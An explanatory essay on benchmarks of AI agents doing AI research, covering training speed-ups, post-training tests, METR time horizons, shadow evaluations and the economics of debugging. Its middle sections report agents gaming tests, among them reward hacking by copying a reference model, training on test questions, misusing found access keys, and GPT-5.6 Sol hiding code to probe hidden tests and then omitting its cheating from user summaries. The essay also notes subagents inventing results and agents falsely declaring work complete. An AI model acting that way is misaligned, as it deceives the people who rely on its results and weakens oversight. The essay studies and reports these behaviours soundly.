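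Scores on other tests of reproducing research have moved in the same direction. CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench because the agent receives the original code and only has to reproduce the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the people who run one leaderboard declared the test solved about a week after publishing Opus 4.5's first results. The model was the same, but the researcher Nicholas Carlini had replaced their harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and they had corrected several grading errors.

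SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, has a harder test in which agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers. According to OpenAI's September 2026 card, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance over six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. PaperBench uses different papers and grading, so this result doesn't show whether Astra would beat the PhD students there, but an early-2025 ranking clearly can't be used to judge models from late 2026.

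### Speeding up training code

OpenAI's current self-improvement tests include one called NanoGPT. The agent gets a program that trains a small language model, along with one H100, a powerful GPU for data centres. It has to change the program so that training reaches a target quality as quickly as possible. The score is

score = clamp((t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline, 0, 1)

t_baseline is the training time of the original program, and t_trial is the training time of the agent's version. The clamp keeps the score between 0 and 1, so an agent that makes training slower gets 0. A score of 1 would require a training time of zero.

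A score of s means that training runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast, so the best human solution, which scores 72.38%, speeds up training about 3.6 times. Halving the training time earns 50% and training ten times as fast earns 90%, so any speed-up beyond that adds less than 10 percentage points.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra improved substantially on GPT-5.5. Sol still scored well below the best human solution. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra outperformed Sol, but it did not claim that Astra had beaten the human record.

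A record is also a much stricter comparison than the human scores in RE-Bench, because it is the best result anyone has achieved. OpenAI's cards don't list how many people worked on it or how many hours they spent. An agent could fall short of the record and still do better than nearly every researcher who had one day for the task.

Anthropic has a similar task, which is to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Anthropic, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On OpenAI's scale, a fourfold speed-up would earn 75% and a 52-fold speed-up 98%, but the two tests start from different programs, and an inefficient program leaves more room for improvement.

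The human figure is the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, and a person who carried on might get much further, so the model's 52-fold speed-up does not make it 13 times as good as a person. A fourfold speed-up is two doublings, at two to four hours each. At the same pace, a 52-fold speed-up, which is 5.7 doublings, would take 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are usually harder, so the real time would probably be longer, and many people might never get there. Even so, a model that does several days of expert optimisation is valuable to a laboratory that pays for training runs.

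Neither result shows that a model can manage a large training run. OpenAI makes this point about NanoGPT, which trains a small model on one GPU and so avoids most of the faults that appear when thousands of GPUs work together.

### Training a model to follow instructions

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on post-training. An agent receives a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and has ten hours on one H100 to improve the model's score on a chosen benchmark. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the instruction-following versions that the models' developers released.

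In this comparison, the developers had whole teams and far more than the agent's ten hours on one GPU. But their models had to be good at many tasks, while the agent could concentrate on one benchmark at a time. An agent with such a narrow goal can sometimes win. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max beat the official version of one model at calling software functions.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) provides results for newer agents that started from the base model Qwen3-4B, which averaged 4.5% before any further training.

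| Benchmark | Official version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 8.0 |
| BFCL (function calls) | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 64.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
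| HumanEval (short programs) | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 46.3 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 27.5 |

Sol averaged about eight points below the official version. It did better than the developers on function calls but far worse on open-ended requests, where Opus 4.8 was much stronger. An average can therefore hide that an agent has a good recipe for one kind of benchmark and almost none for another.

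OpenAI uses a shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite, with five hours instead of ten and 12 combinations of three base models and four benchmarks. Its score is

score = clamp((S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base), 0, 1)

S_trial is the benchmark score of the model the agent trained, S_base is the score of the model it started with, and S_instruct is the score of the official version. A result of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the agent matched or beat the developers. If we apply this formula to the averages in the table, Sol closed about 79% of the gap and GPT-5.5 about 57%. OpenAI's method would give an agent with one outstanding result a lower figure than this calculation does, because it caps each combination at 1.

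OpenAI found that Sol and Terra often relied on a narrow set of strategies and could not reliably design full recipes for different base models and goals. Models that spent more effort on reasoning sometimes got worse results because they aimed too narrowly at the benchmark. This is a failure of research judgement, which faster coding would not necessarily prevent.

### Raising a score and finding a fault

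An agent can do well on many of these tests by trial and error. METR gave agents a scoring function on most RE-Bench tasks, and on NanoGPT an agent can time each version of its program. The agent can make a change, measure the result and keep the change if the score improves. If one change in 20 helps and the agent tries 100, it will find about five improvements, whether or not it understands why they work. PaperBench is an exception, because the agent has to guess what the judge will look for.

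Research debugging gives much less guidance. In the invented example of the missing end marker, an agent that treated the drop as an optimisation problem might try different learning rates and raise the score by a few points without fixing the loss mask. The better score would make the fault harder to notice.

The researcher needed experiments that would rule out explanations, even if they didn't improve the score. Her second overnight run didn't improve it, but it showed that her filter had not caused the drop. An agent that keeps only changes that improve a score could discard its most useful evidence.

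A high NanoGPT score is some evidence of debugging ability, because an agent that speeds up a training program has to find bottlenecks and fix the bugs it introduces. A good result on faults the agent didn't create would be stronger evidence.

Agents also sometimes cheat to improve a visible score. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Neev Parikh of METR, describes an RE-Bench agent that met the requirements of a training task without training anything. It altered the reference model and copied it over, which gave a training time of zero. *PostTrainBench* reports agents that trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of making one, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

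The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's July card, Sol often described its strategy as cheating in its reasoning but played this down or left it out in its summary for the user.

### Tests of finding faults

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a test much closer to research debugging. Each task is a complete code repository with one training bug that never raises an error. In one task, the optimiser reuses old values when it should have none. In another, the program reports that it has finished a pass through the data when it hasn't processed a single batch.

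The agent has to reproduce the fault, repair it and run a command that exercises the repaired part. The grading combines a hidden test of the repository with an AI judge that reads the code change, the log and the written answer, so an agent can't pass with a convincing explanation alone. This is a good design for research bugs, because a working repair is much harder to fake than a plausible diagnosis. As in OpenAI's debugging test, the agent can assume from the start that there is a bug, and here it can also rely on the bug being in the repository.

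TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of failed laboratory procedures, provides the most useful human comparison for fault-finding. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals, against 36.4% for the 80th-percentile expert. There were only 12 experts, so that percentile depends on two or three people's results. Still, the lead is large, and Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers because the procedures are not available online.

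This suggests that a frontier model can diagnose an unfamiliar failure better than most specialists who have only a written description. The specialists might catch up if they had a week to run new experiments, since extra time helped people a lot in PaperBench.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's testers estimate a time horizon by running each agent six times on over a hundred tasks, including some from RE-Bench, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They mark each run as a success or failure, then fit the logistic curve described earlier by choosing the horizon h and steepness β that best match the results.

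In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3 and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The later forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models in METR's updated data.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds across two-hour tasks as a group, but its odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher with a two-hour bug therefore can't count on GPT-5 to fix it after enough attempts.

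The method works well when an agent succeeds on most short tasks and fails on most long ones, because the curve then crosses 50% within the range of task lengths tested. Current models succeed on so many of METR's tasks that the crossing point lies near or beyond the longest ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

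A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose an agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks is p, and ignore all the other tasks. The logistic curve then gives

h = 8 hours × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If β is 0.6, a success rate of 70% gives a horizon of about 33 hours, 80% gives 81 hours, and 90% gives 311 hours. With five such tasks and six runs of each, a difference of ten percentage points is only three runs. METR's actual calculation uses many more tasks, but only the longest ones provide much information about a model that solves nearly all the others.

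The human times are uncertain too. For some tasks, METR has no reliable measurements, so it relies on experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. The measured times come from people without a maintainer's context, so METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would need.

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon range from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counts runs in which the model cheated. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, follows METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure and has a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated on its standard harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

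When METR left out the runs in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the resulting estimate of 71 hours was so uncertain. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Counting all cheating runs as passes, or all of them as failures, gives the wrong result for some runs. A model that copies an expected answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to solve it honestly if cheating had been impossible. OpenAI suggests that the cheating may come partly from training that made Sol more persistent. If so, persistence could help a model get through a long debugging job but also lead it to break the rules when it gets stuck.

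How often models cheat also seems to depend on the test. In cybersecurity evaluations, the UK institute saw Sol try to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR notes that the wording of instructions can also affect the rate. A time horizon measured with one set of prompts may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model would behave in a laboratory's own code.

Stricter rules and better-protected tests would reduce the cheating, but METR would still need longer tasks. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as repairing a complex system step by step, with each fix revealing a new problem, which is close to research debugging. To measure a horizon of 71 hours, METR would need tasks that take skilled people about two weeks, and enough people to finish them. People often fail at long tasks too, so METR might pay for weeks of expert work and get no usable completion times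 from much of it.

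## Whole research projects judged by the papers' original authors

PaperBench and most of the other tests above define success before the agent starts. In a real project, a researcher also has to decide what to test, how much evidence is enough and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two such projects. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including their own debugging, but the experts who judged their two papers rejected both.

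Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, its answer isn't online or in the agent's training data. The authors have worked on the question for months, so they should notice mistakes that an ordinary reviewer would miss.

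Other developers have sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, but acceptance depends partly on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

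### The two projects

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, from a group including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can control traits such as formality or caution. The TabPFN paper, from a group including researchers at the University of Toronto, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct answers for the new data.

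Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had 120 hours, later extended to 144, with a virtual machine, web access, credits for rented GPUs and $3,000 to spend on model use. An agent could delegate work to subagents, which were other instances of the model. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a referee would. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought were sufficient.

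The testers intervened three times. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers to be easier to read.

### What the agents did unaided

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews through the web and email, and typeset their papers. This surprised the study's coauthors. Nine of the eleven surveyed before the runs had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

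Some of this work was debugging. In the TabPFN run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing and restarting, and the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. A later problem was closer to a silent bug, in which repeating the experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the paper's negative finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error, which it had a reason to ignore because a positive finding would have made the paper more attractive.

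The main agents, which had explicit instructions to double-check their subagents' work, also caught five cases across the runs in which subagents had invented or misreported results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion, a much better record than GPT-5.6 Sol's in METR's tests.

This is encouraging, but there are no human times for any of these bugs, so they may have been far easier than the ones in OpenAI's set. Nobody also knows how many silent bugs the agents missed. The agents couldn't fix the bug in OpenClaw, which mishandled the signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning and crashed the session. The testers' patch restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run.

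### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1.

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, called that conclusion "a huge leap". He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, so that much narrower finding is probably correct.

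The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's outputs. It beat two established methods on artificially altered data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes in data (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Nguyen thought the alarm copied earlier work.

The Personas agent picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait. Since it had trained the model on text full of such words, the count could rise without any deeper change in the model's behaviour. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". He also objected that the agent's method had no advantage over an existing one in a fair comparison. He did find it significant that a model could pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving very misaligned answers, but only because this was unexpected.

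Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. But both authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents started well but went wrong when their first experiments gave disappointing results.

### Five failures, and which would hurt a debugger

The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, according to two of its leaders in their summary for AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes.

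**The agents were poor judges of what is publishable.** They relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The TabPFN agent used datasets with real-world changes only in a final set of experiments. The agents' own reviewer mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, which made the papers look closer to acceptance than they were.

A researcher who is debugging needs to know when she has enough evidence to call the bug fixed, though not what a conference will accept. Agents often misjudge when they have enough evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of scientific workflows in which 641 of 849 failed runs in one harness ended with a message that the work was complete. If the bug is silent, a researcher might believe such a message for weeks.

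The agents were uncreative at solving problems. When reviewers attacked the basis of a study, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. The TabPFN agent received a "Weak Reject" in each of its ten rounds of review and revision. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

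The hardest bugs require creativity, though many others, like the missing end marker, need little. An agent that could only try variations of the same test would have been as stuck on ByteDance's timing fault as the developers were.

**Ineffective backtracking.** The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never changed its approach again and instead argued that the detector it had been asked for could not exist. It could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

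Never returning to a rejected idea would probably do the most damage in debugging. Suppose a quick test misses the true cause of a bug 40% of the time. An agent that tests each cause only once will rule out the true one in 40% of cases, however much time it has left. Repeating each test once before giving up would cut that to 16%, if the errors are independent. An agent that doesn't retest may report that the code is fine and the researcher's idea is bad, and she may then abandon an idea that works.

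The agents showed poor awareness of their resources. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 on model use, well under half of their budgets. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

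Rushing matters more when a test takes all night than when it takes ten minutes, because the agent has to choose which runs are worth the wait, and agents that misjudge time this badly would choose poorly. Stopping early is easier to correct, because the harness or a person can prompt the agent to continue.

Each agent was told to use its one paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest AI reviewing tool available to it, but only one did. The agents also acknowledged the rules on how long to explore, then ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to how the harness manages text during long jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness periodically condenses the earlier work, and instructions can get lost.

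Forgetting is also a problem in a debugging job that lasts days. An agent that forgets which causes it has ruled out will waste time checking them again. Worse, if it forgets a rule such as "don't change the scoring program", it may hide the bug instead of fixing it.

These failures are still indirect evidence about debugging, because a good repair can restore the expected result, whereas the two agents had no comparable signal that they had answered their question.

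### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, to check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the poor results. They kept the same limits on time and model spending. The new agent also ran experiments that were too small, made no novel contribution and produced a paper with badly formatted figures. The agent's own reviewer rejected the drafts, but the study gives no score from the original authors.

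It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It used most of the money to test hypotheses, so it had little left for a large experiment when it finally chose a hypothesis. The difference may come partly from the harness, which sent the agent back to work with a new review whenever it stopped with time and money left.

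The rerun had one clear improvement: the agent found and used a dataset with a real-world change. It also reported its negative result honestly.

The model and harness both changed but the outcome was similar, so a quirk of either one is unlikely to have caused the failures. A much better harness might still help. A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the harness as much as on the model.

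Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve the harness by giving the logs of their pilot runs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, and asking it to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to solve the main problems. More reasoning did help, since pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without it had produced much worse papers.

### Two papers and reviewers who were not blind

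Two projects are a tiny sample, and an agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still have a one in four chance of failing both. Bad luck is a less likely explanation given the scores, since neither paper came close to acceptance, and the pilots and the rerun failed in similar ways. But both questions called for new ideas, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that agents might do better on incremental research. They also don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended work. OpenAI's later claim to have an automated research intern, for instance, concerns well-defined tasks under human direction.

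The study also lacks a proper human baseline. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time than the agents did. Nobody asked outside researchers to answer the same question in six days, and many good ones might have failed too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused, and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not their number. This fairly defends the verdict on the papers, but it doesn't establish how the agents compare with people.

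The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study, all of which could have biased their judgments. Africa, for example, wrote that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", though the agent had never seen that paper. He made the remark in a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark of open research problems, notes that the authors graded the attempts only after they had been submitted. Criteria fixed in advance would give reviewers less room to favour their own approach.

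Kirgis and colleagues argue that the papers were too poor for bias to explain the result, and they invite other experts to judge the work. At first, outsiders could fully check only the Personas run, because the team withheld the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs while the original paper was still unpublished.

The AI reviewing subagent saw only the finished paper and raised many of the same objections as the experts, which gives some independent support to their criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues concede that it might reject any paper, since it never reviewed a good one. The team could test this by giving it the two human papers.

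The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The team recruited coauthors with different views and recorded predictions before the runs. The median coauthor gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that the original authors would rate at least a weak accept. For future studies, the team wants to include people who disagree with it.

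### Newer models

These results date from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the study with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. The project behind the study intends to release a new evaluation every month or two, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), but no shadow evaluation of a newer model appears to be public yet.

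Evidence from other tests is mixed. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives "No" as the early answer from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. In November 2026, however, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills AI research needs are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. GPT-6 Astra, released after the shadow evaluations, might therefore do better on the same two questions, though its high debugging score is only weak evidence for that.

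## How much time a solved task can save

GPT-6 Astra fixed about 78% of the bugs in OpenAI's test, but an agent with that success rate saves less than 78% of the work, because someone still has to explain each bug, check the answer, and find the cause when the agent fails. On short bugs, this can take more time than the agent saves. Even a large time saving on debugging speeds up a whole project only modestly, unless other parts of the work get faster too.

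### From a success rate to hours

Suppose a researcher would need T hours to fix a bug alone. Briefing the agent takes her b hours, checking its answer takes r hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If she does the whole job herself after a failure, then

expected human time = b + r + (1 − p) × T

In one invented case, a bug would take a researcher eight hours to fix alone, briefing the agent takes 15 minutes, checking its work takes an hour and the agent succeeds 78% of the time. Her expected time with the agent is 0.25 + 1 + 0.22 × 8, or about 3 hours, which is 2.7 times as fast as working alone. In a second invented case, the bug would take her an hour and a half, the briefing takes 15 minutes, the check takes 45 minutes and the agent succeeds half the time. Her expected time is then 1.75 hours, 15 minutes longer than working alone.

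The agent saves time only if p × T is greater than b + r. This requires a success rate above 16% for the eight-hour bug and above 67% for the 90-minute bug.

Handing over a long bug saves more time if the agent fixes it, but agents fail more often on long tasks, and an average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose half of the bugs take two hours and the agent fixes 98% of them, while the other half take 14 hours and it fixes 58%. The averages are still eight hours per bug and a 78% success rate, but the failures are now mostly long bugs. Her expected time therefore rises from 3 hours to 4.2, and the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 1.9.

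OpenAI has used almost the same formula for other professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated that professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do each of 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its answers 90 times as fast as a person, but they beat the human version only 39% of the time. Trying the model once and having the person redo the failures was therefore 1.12 times as fast as the person working alone. With the older GPT-4o, this approach was slower than working alone.

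These are 2025 models, and the calculation is harsh on them because it treats every answer that didn't beat the professional's as worthless, although the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing answers was "acceptable but subpar". But even a much better model's answers would take time to review. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that review and GPT-5's running time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times, even if every answer were right.

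Retrying after a failure can help. If each attempt at the eight-hour bug had an independent 78% chance of success, she would need 1.6 hours on average to get a correct fix. But GPT-5's repeated failures on some of METR's tasks suggest that some bugs are beyond a given agent, and each retry on those wastes up to another hour and a quarter.

### Wrong diagnoses that pass the check

The formula assumes that the researcher recognises every wrong diagnosis, which is unrealistic for silent bugs. Suppose her check misses a share m of them, and each one she accepts costs c hours later. Then

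expected human time = b + r + (1 − p) × ((1 − m) × T + m × c)

In the eight-hour bug example, suppose she misses one wrong diagnosis in five and spends a 40-hour week working on a false result each time. She accepts a wrong diagnosis in only 4.4% of cases, but her expected time rises from 3 hours to 4.4 hours.

For such cases, Lijo proposes the *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors that get through per task. The researcher saves about 5.3 hours per bug, not counting time lost to accepted errors. If she makes no wrong diagnoses when she works alone, the agent adds 0.044 errors per bug, so the break-even figure is 121 hours. The agent is then worth using unless an accepted error wastes more than about three working weeks. Most errors probably waste less, but one that forces a team to restart a large training run, as happened with SmolLM3, could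 easily waste more.

If she skipped the check, her recorded time would be 15 minutes, an apparent 32-fold speed-up. But she would accept all of the agent's wrong diagnoses, and the time later lost to them would bring the expected total to 9 hours, longer than working alone. A study that timed her only until she closed the bug would report the speed-up and leave out the lost time.

How long should she check? Lijo adapts a model from search theory, in which the chance of overlooking a flaw falls exponentially with the time spent looking. Let k be the average time needed to find a flaw that is there, and q the agent's error rate. The best checking time is

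r = k × ln(q / q*), where q* = k / (c − T)

When the agent's error rate is below q*, checking takes more time than it saves. Above q*, a researcher who checks for the best length of time accepts wrong diagnoses at the rate q*, however good the agent is. A better agent makes fewer errors, but she then checks for less time and misses a larger share of them, so the rate stays the same. The table applies the model to the eight-hour bug, with c still at 40 hours.

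| Invented case | Best checking time | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Expected time, with later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws take 1 hour to find, agent fails 22% | 2.0 hours | 3.1% | 5.0 hours |
| Flaws take 1 hour to find, agent fails 11% | 1.3 hours | 3.1% | 3.4 hours |
| Flaws take 15 minutes to find, agent fails 22% | 0.8 hours | 0.8% | 3.1 hours |

Finding flaws four times faster saves slightly more time than halving the agent's failures, and only the faster checks reduce the number of wrong diagnoses she accepts. The exact figures depend on the exponential assumption, which may not fit debugging. But an agent that provides a small test in which the fault appears and disappears is probably more useful than one that is right a little more often but offers only an explanation. She can easily confirm the missing end marker by printing one training example before and after the fix. Ruling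 out a plausible but wrong explanation of ByteDance's timing fault would have been expensive, because each test needed another large training run.

People may also check too little because they trust the agent too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the reviewer was told an error rate that was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures than when it was told the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used a single model and no people, so it is only weak evidence of how researchers would behave.

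A high test score can't justify skipping the check either. If q* is 3.1%, as in the first row of the table, she would need about 95 correct diagnoses in a row to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below that. OpenAI's set has 41 bugs, so at the same confidence level, even a perfect score would only show that the error rate is below about 7%.

### Debugging as one part of a project

A researcher also reads, plans, writes code, waits for results and argues about them. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up S of a whole project when a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

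S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If debugging takes 20% of the time and becomes 2.7 times as fast, the project's speedup S is 1 / (0.8 + 0.074), or 1.14, a gain of about 14%. If debugging took no time at all, S would be 1 / 0.8, so the gain can't exceed 25%. The 20% is an assumption. If debugging took 40% of the time instead, the same agent would speed up the project by 34%, and the gain couldn't exceed 67%.

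Saving human time also doesn't necessarily save calendar time. In the invented example of the filtered maths exercises, two of the tests were overnight training runs, and no agent could have made the GPUs finish sooner. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, lists computing power for large experiments and the time experiments take to run among the likely bottlenecks. It also lists eliminating subtle bugs as a possible gain. An agent that catches a bug before a run starts saves the whole run, which could be worth far more than the researcher's hours.

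While an agent works, the researcher can do something else or start more agents. But if she spends an hour and a quarter briefing and checking for each bug, she can handle at most six bugs in an eight-hour day, however many agents she runs, and fewer than three if she has to redo the 22% that fail. Switching between bugs would take more of her time.

Parallel work also makes the time saved hard to measure. Some developers told METR (2026) that they struggled to report how long they spent on a task because they often worked on an unrelated one while the agent was running.

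### Time saved and value gained

Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. If debugging takes less of her time, she might try riskier experiments that break more often, or investigate odd results she would once have ignored. When an agent fixes a bug that would have taken her eight hours, it saves her those hours only if she would otherwise have worked on the bug herself.

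METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of what AI adds to productivity. The first compares how long a person takes with and without AI on her *old tasks*, the ones she did before AI was available. The second makes the same comparison for her *new tasks*, the ones she chooses now that AI is available. The third measures the value of what she produces.

In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Before AI, a document takes her one hour and a pull request takes five. AI cuts the pull request to one hour but doesn't help with documents. Her old day's work, four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, now takes 4.8 hours, a 67% gain in speed. Her new day's work, four documents and four pull requests, would have taken 24 hours before AI, a 200% gain. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents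 and pull requests, so the value of her day's work rises by 124%.

The gain in value lies between the other two if people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. METR's own trial of experienced developers showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps.

METR calls a task that somebody does only because AI has reduced the effort it takes a "Cadillac task". Estimates of how long people would have needed to do an agent's work are especially misleading for such tasks. For instance, an engineer in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026 would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic did not save four years. The fixes may still have been valuable, since they made one class of errors a thousand times rarer.

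How much the freedom to change tasks adds depends on whether extra debugging can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a standard formula that can be written with the same f and s:

S = (f × s^(σ−1) + 1 − f)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The gain in the invented project is then 14%. It rises to 22% as σ approaches 1. If σ is 1 or more, the gain can grow without limit as debugging gets faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) puts σ at 0.25 for AI-generated code and human review. If the same value applied to debugging and the rest of research, the project's gain would be 16%, and it could not exceed 35% however fast debugging became.

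Kwa argues that assuming a fixed ratio between coding and other work is too pessimistic for AI research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, their code output could at most double. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in code output. The argument isn't conclusive because some of the new code may be wordy or barely useful, but a lot of it would have to be useless to explain the difference.

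Research speed also depends on computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, a 22% gain in what researchers can do speeds up research by about 12%.

### Bottlenecks and feedback

These calculations treat the agent's ability as fixed. A small gain could grow if faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for "self-sustaining acceleration", where this loop keeps accelerating without more people or computing power.

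Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. In its basic version, self-sustaining acceleration requires

x + y × z > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The direct effect of efficiency on the pace of further improvements is x, which has usually been well below 1 in other industries because good ideas become harder to find. The effect of efficiency on the models' abilities is z, and the effect of those abilities on the pace of improvements is y. Because y and z multiply, a bottleneck that brings either close to zero breaks the loop.

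Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the AI researchers as possible bottlenecks. They also consider a case in which AI helps to improve only one of two algorithms that a training run needs. If the computing costs of the two add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

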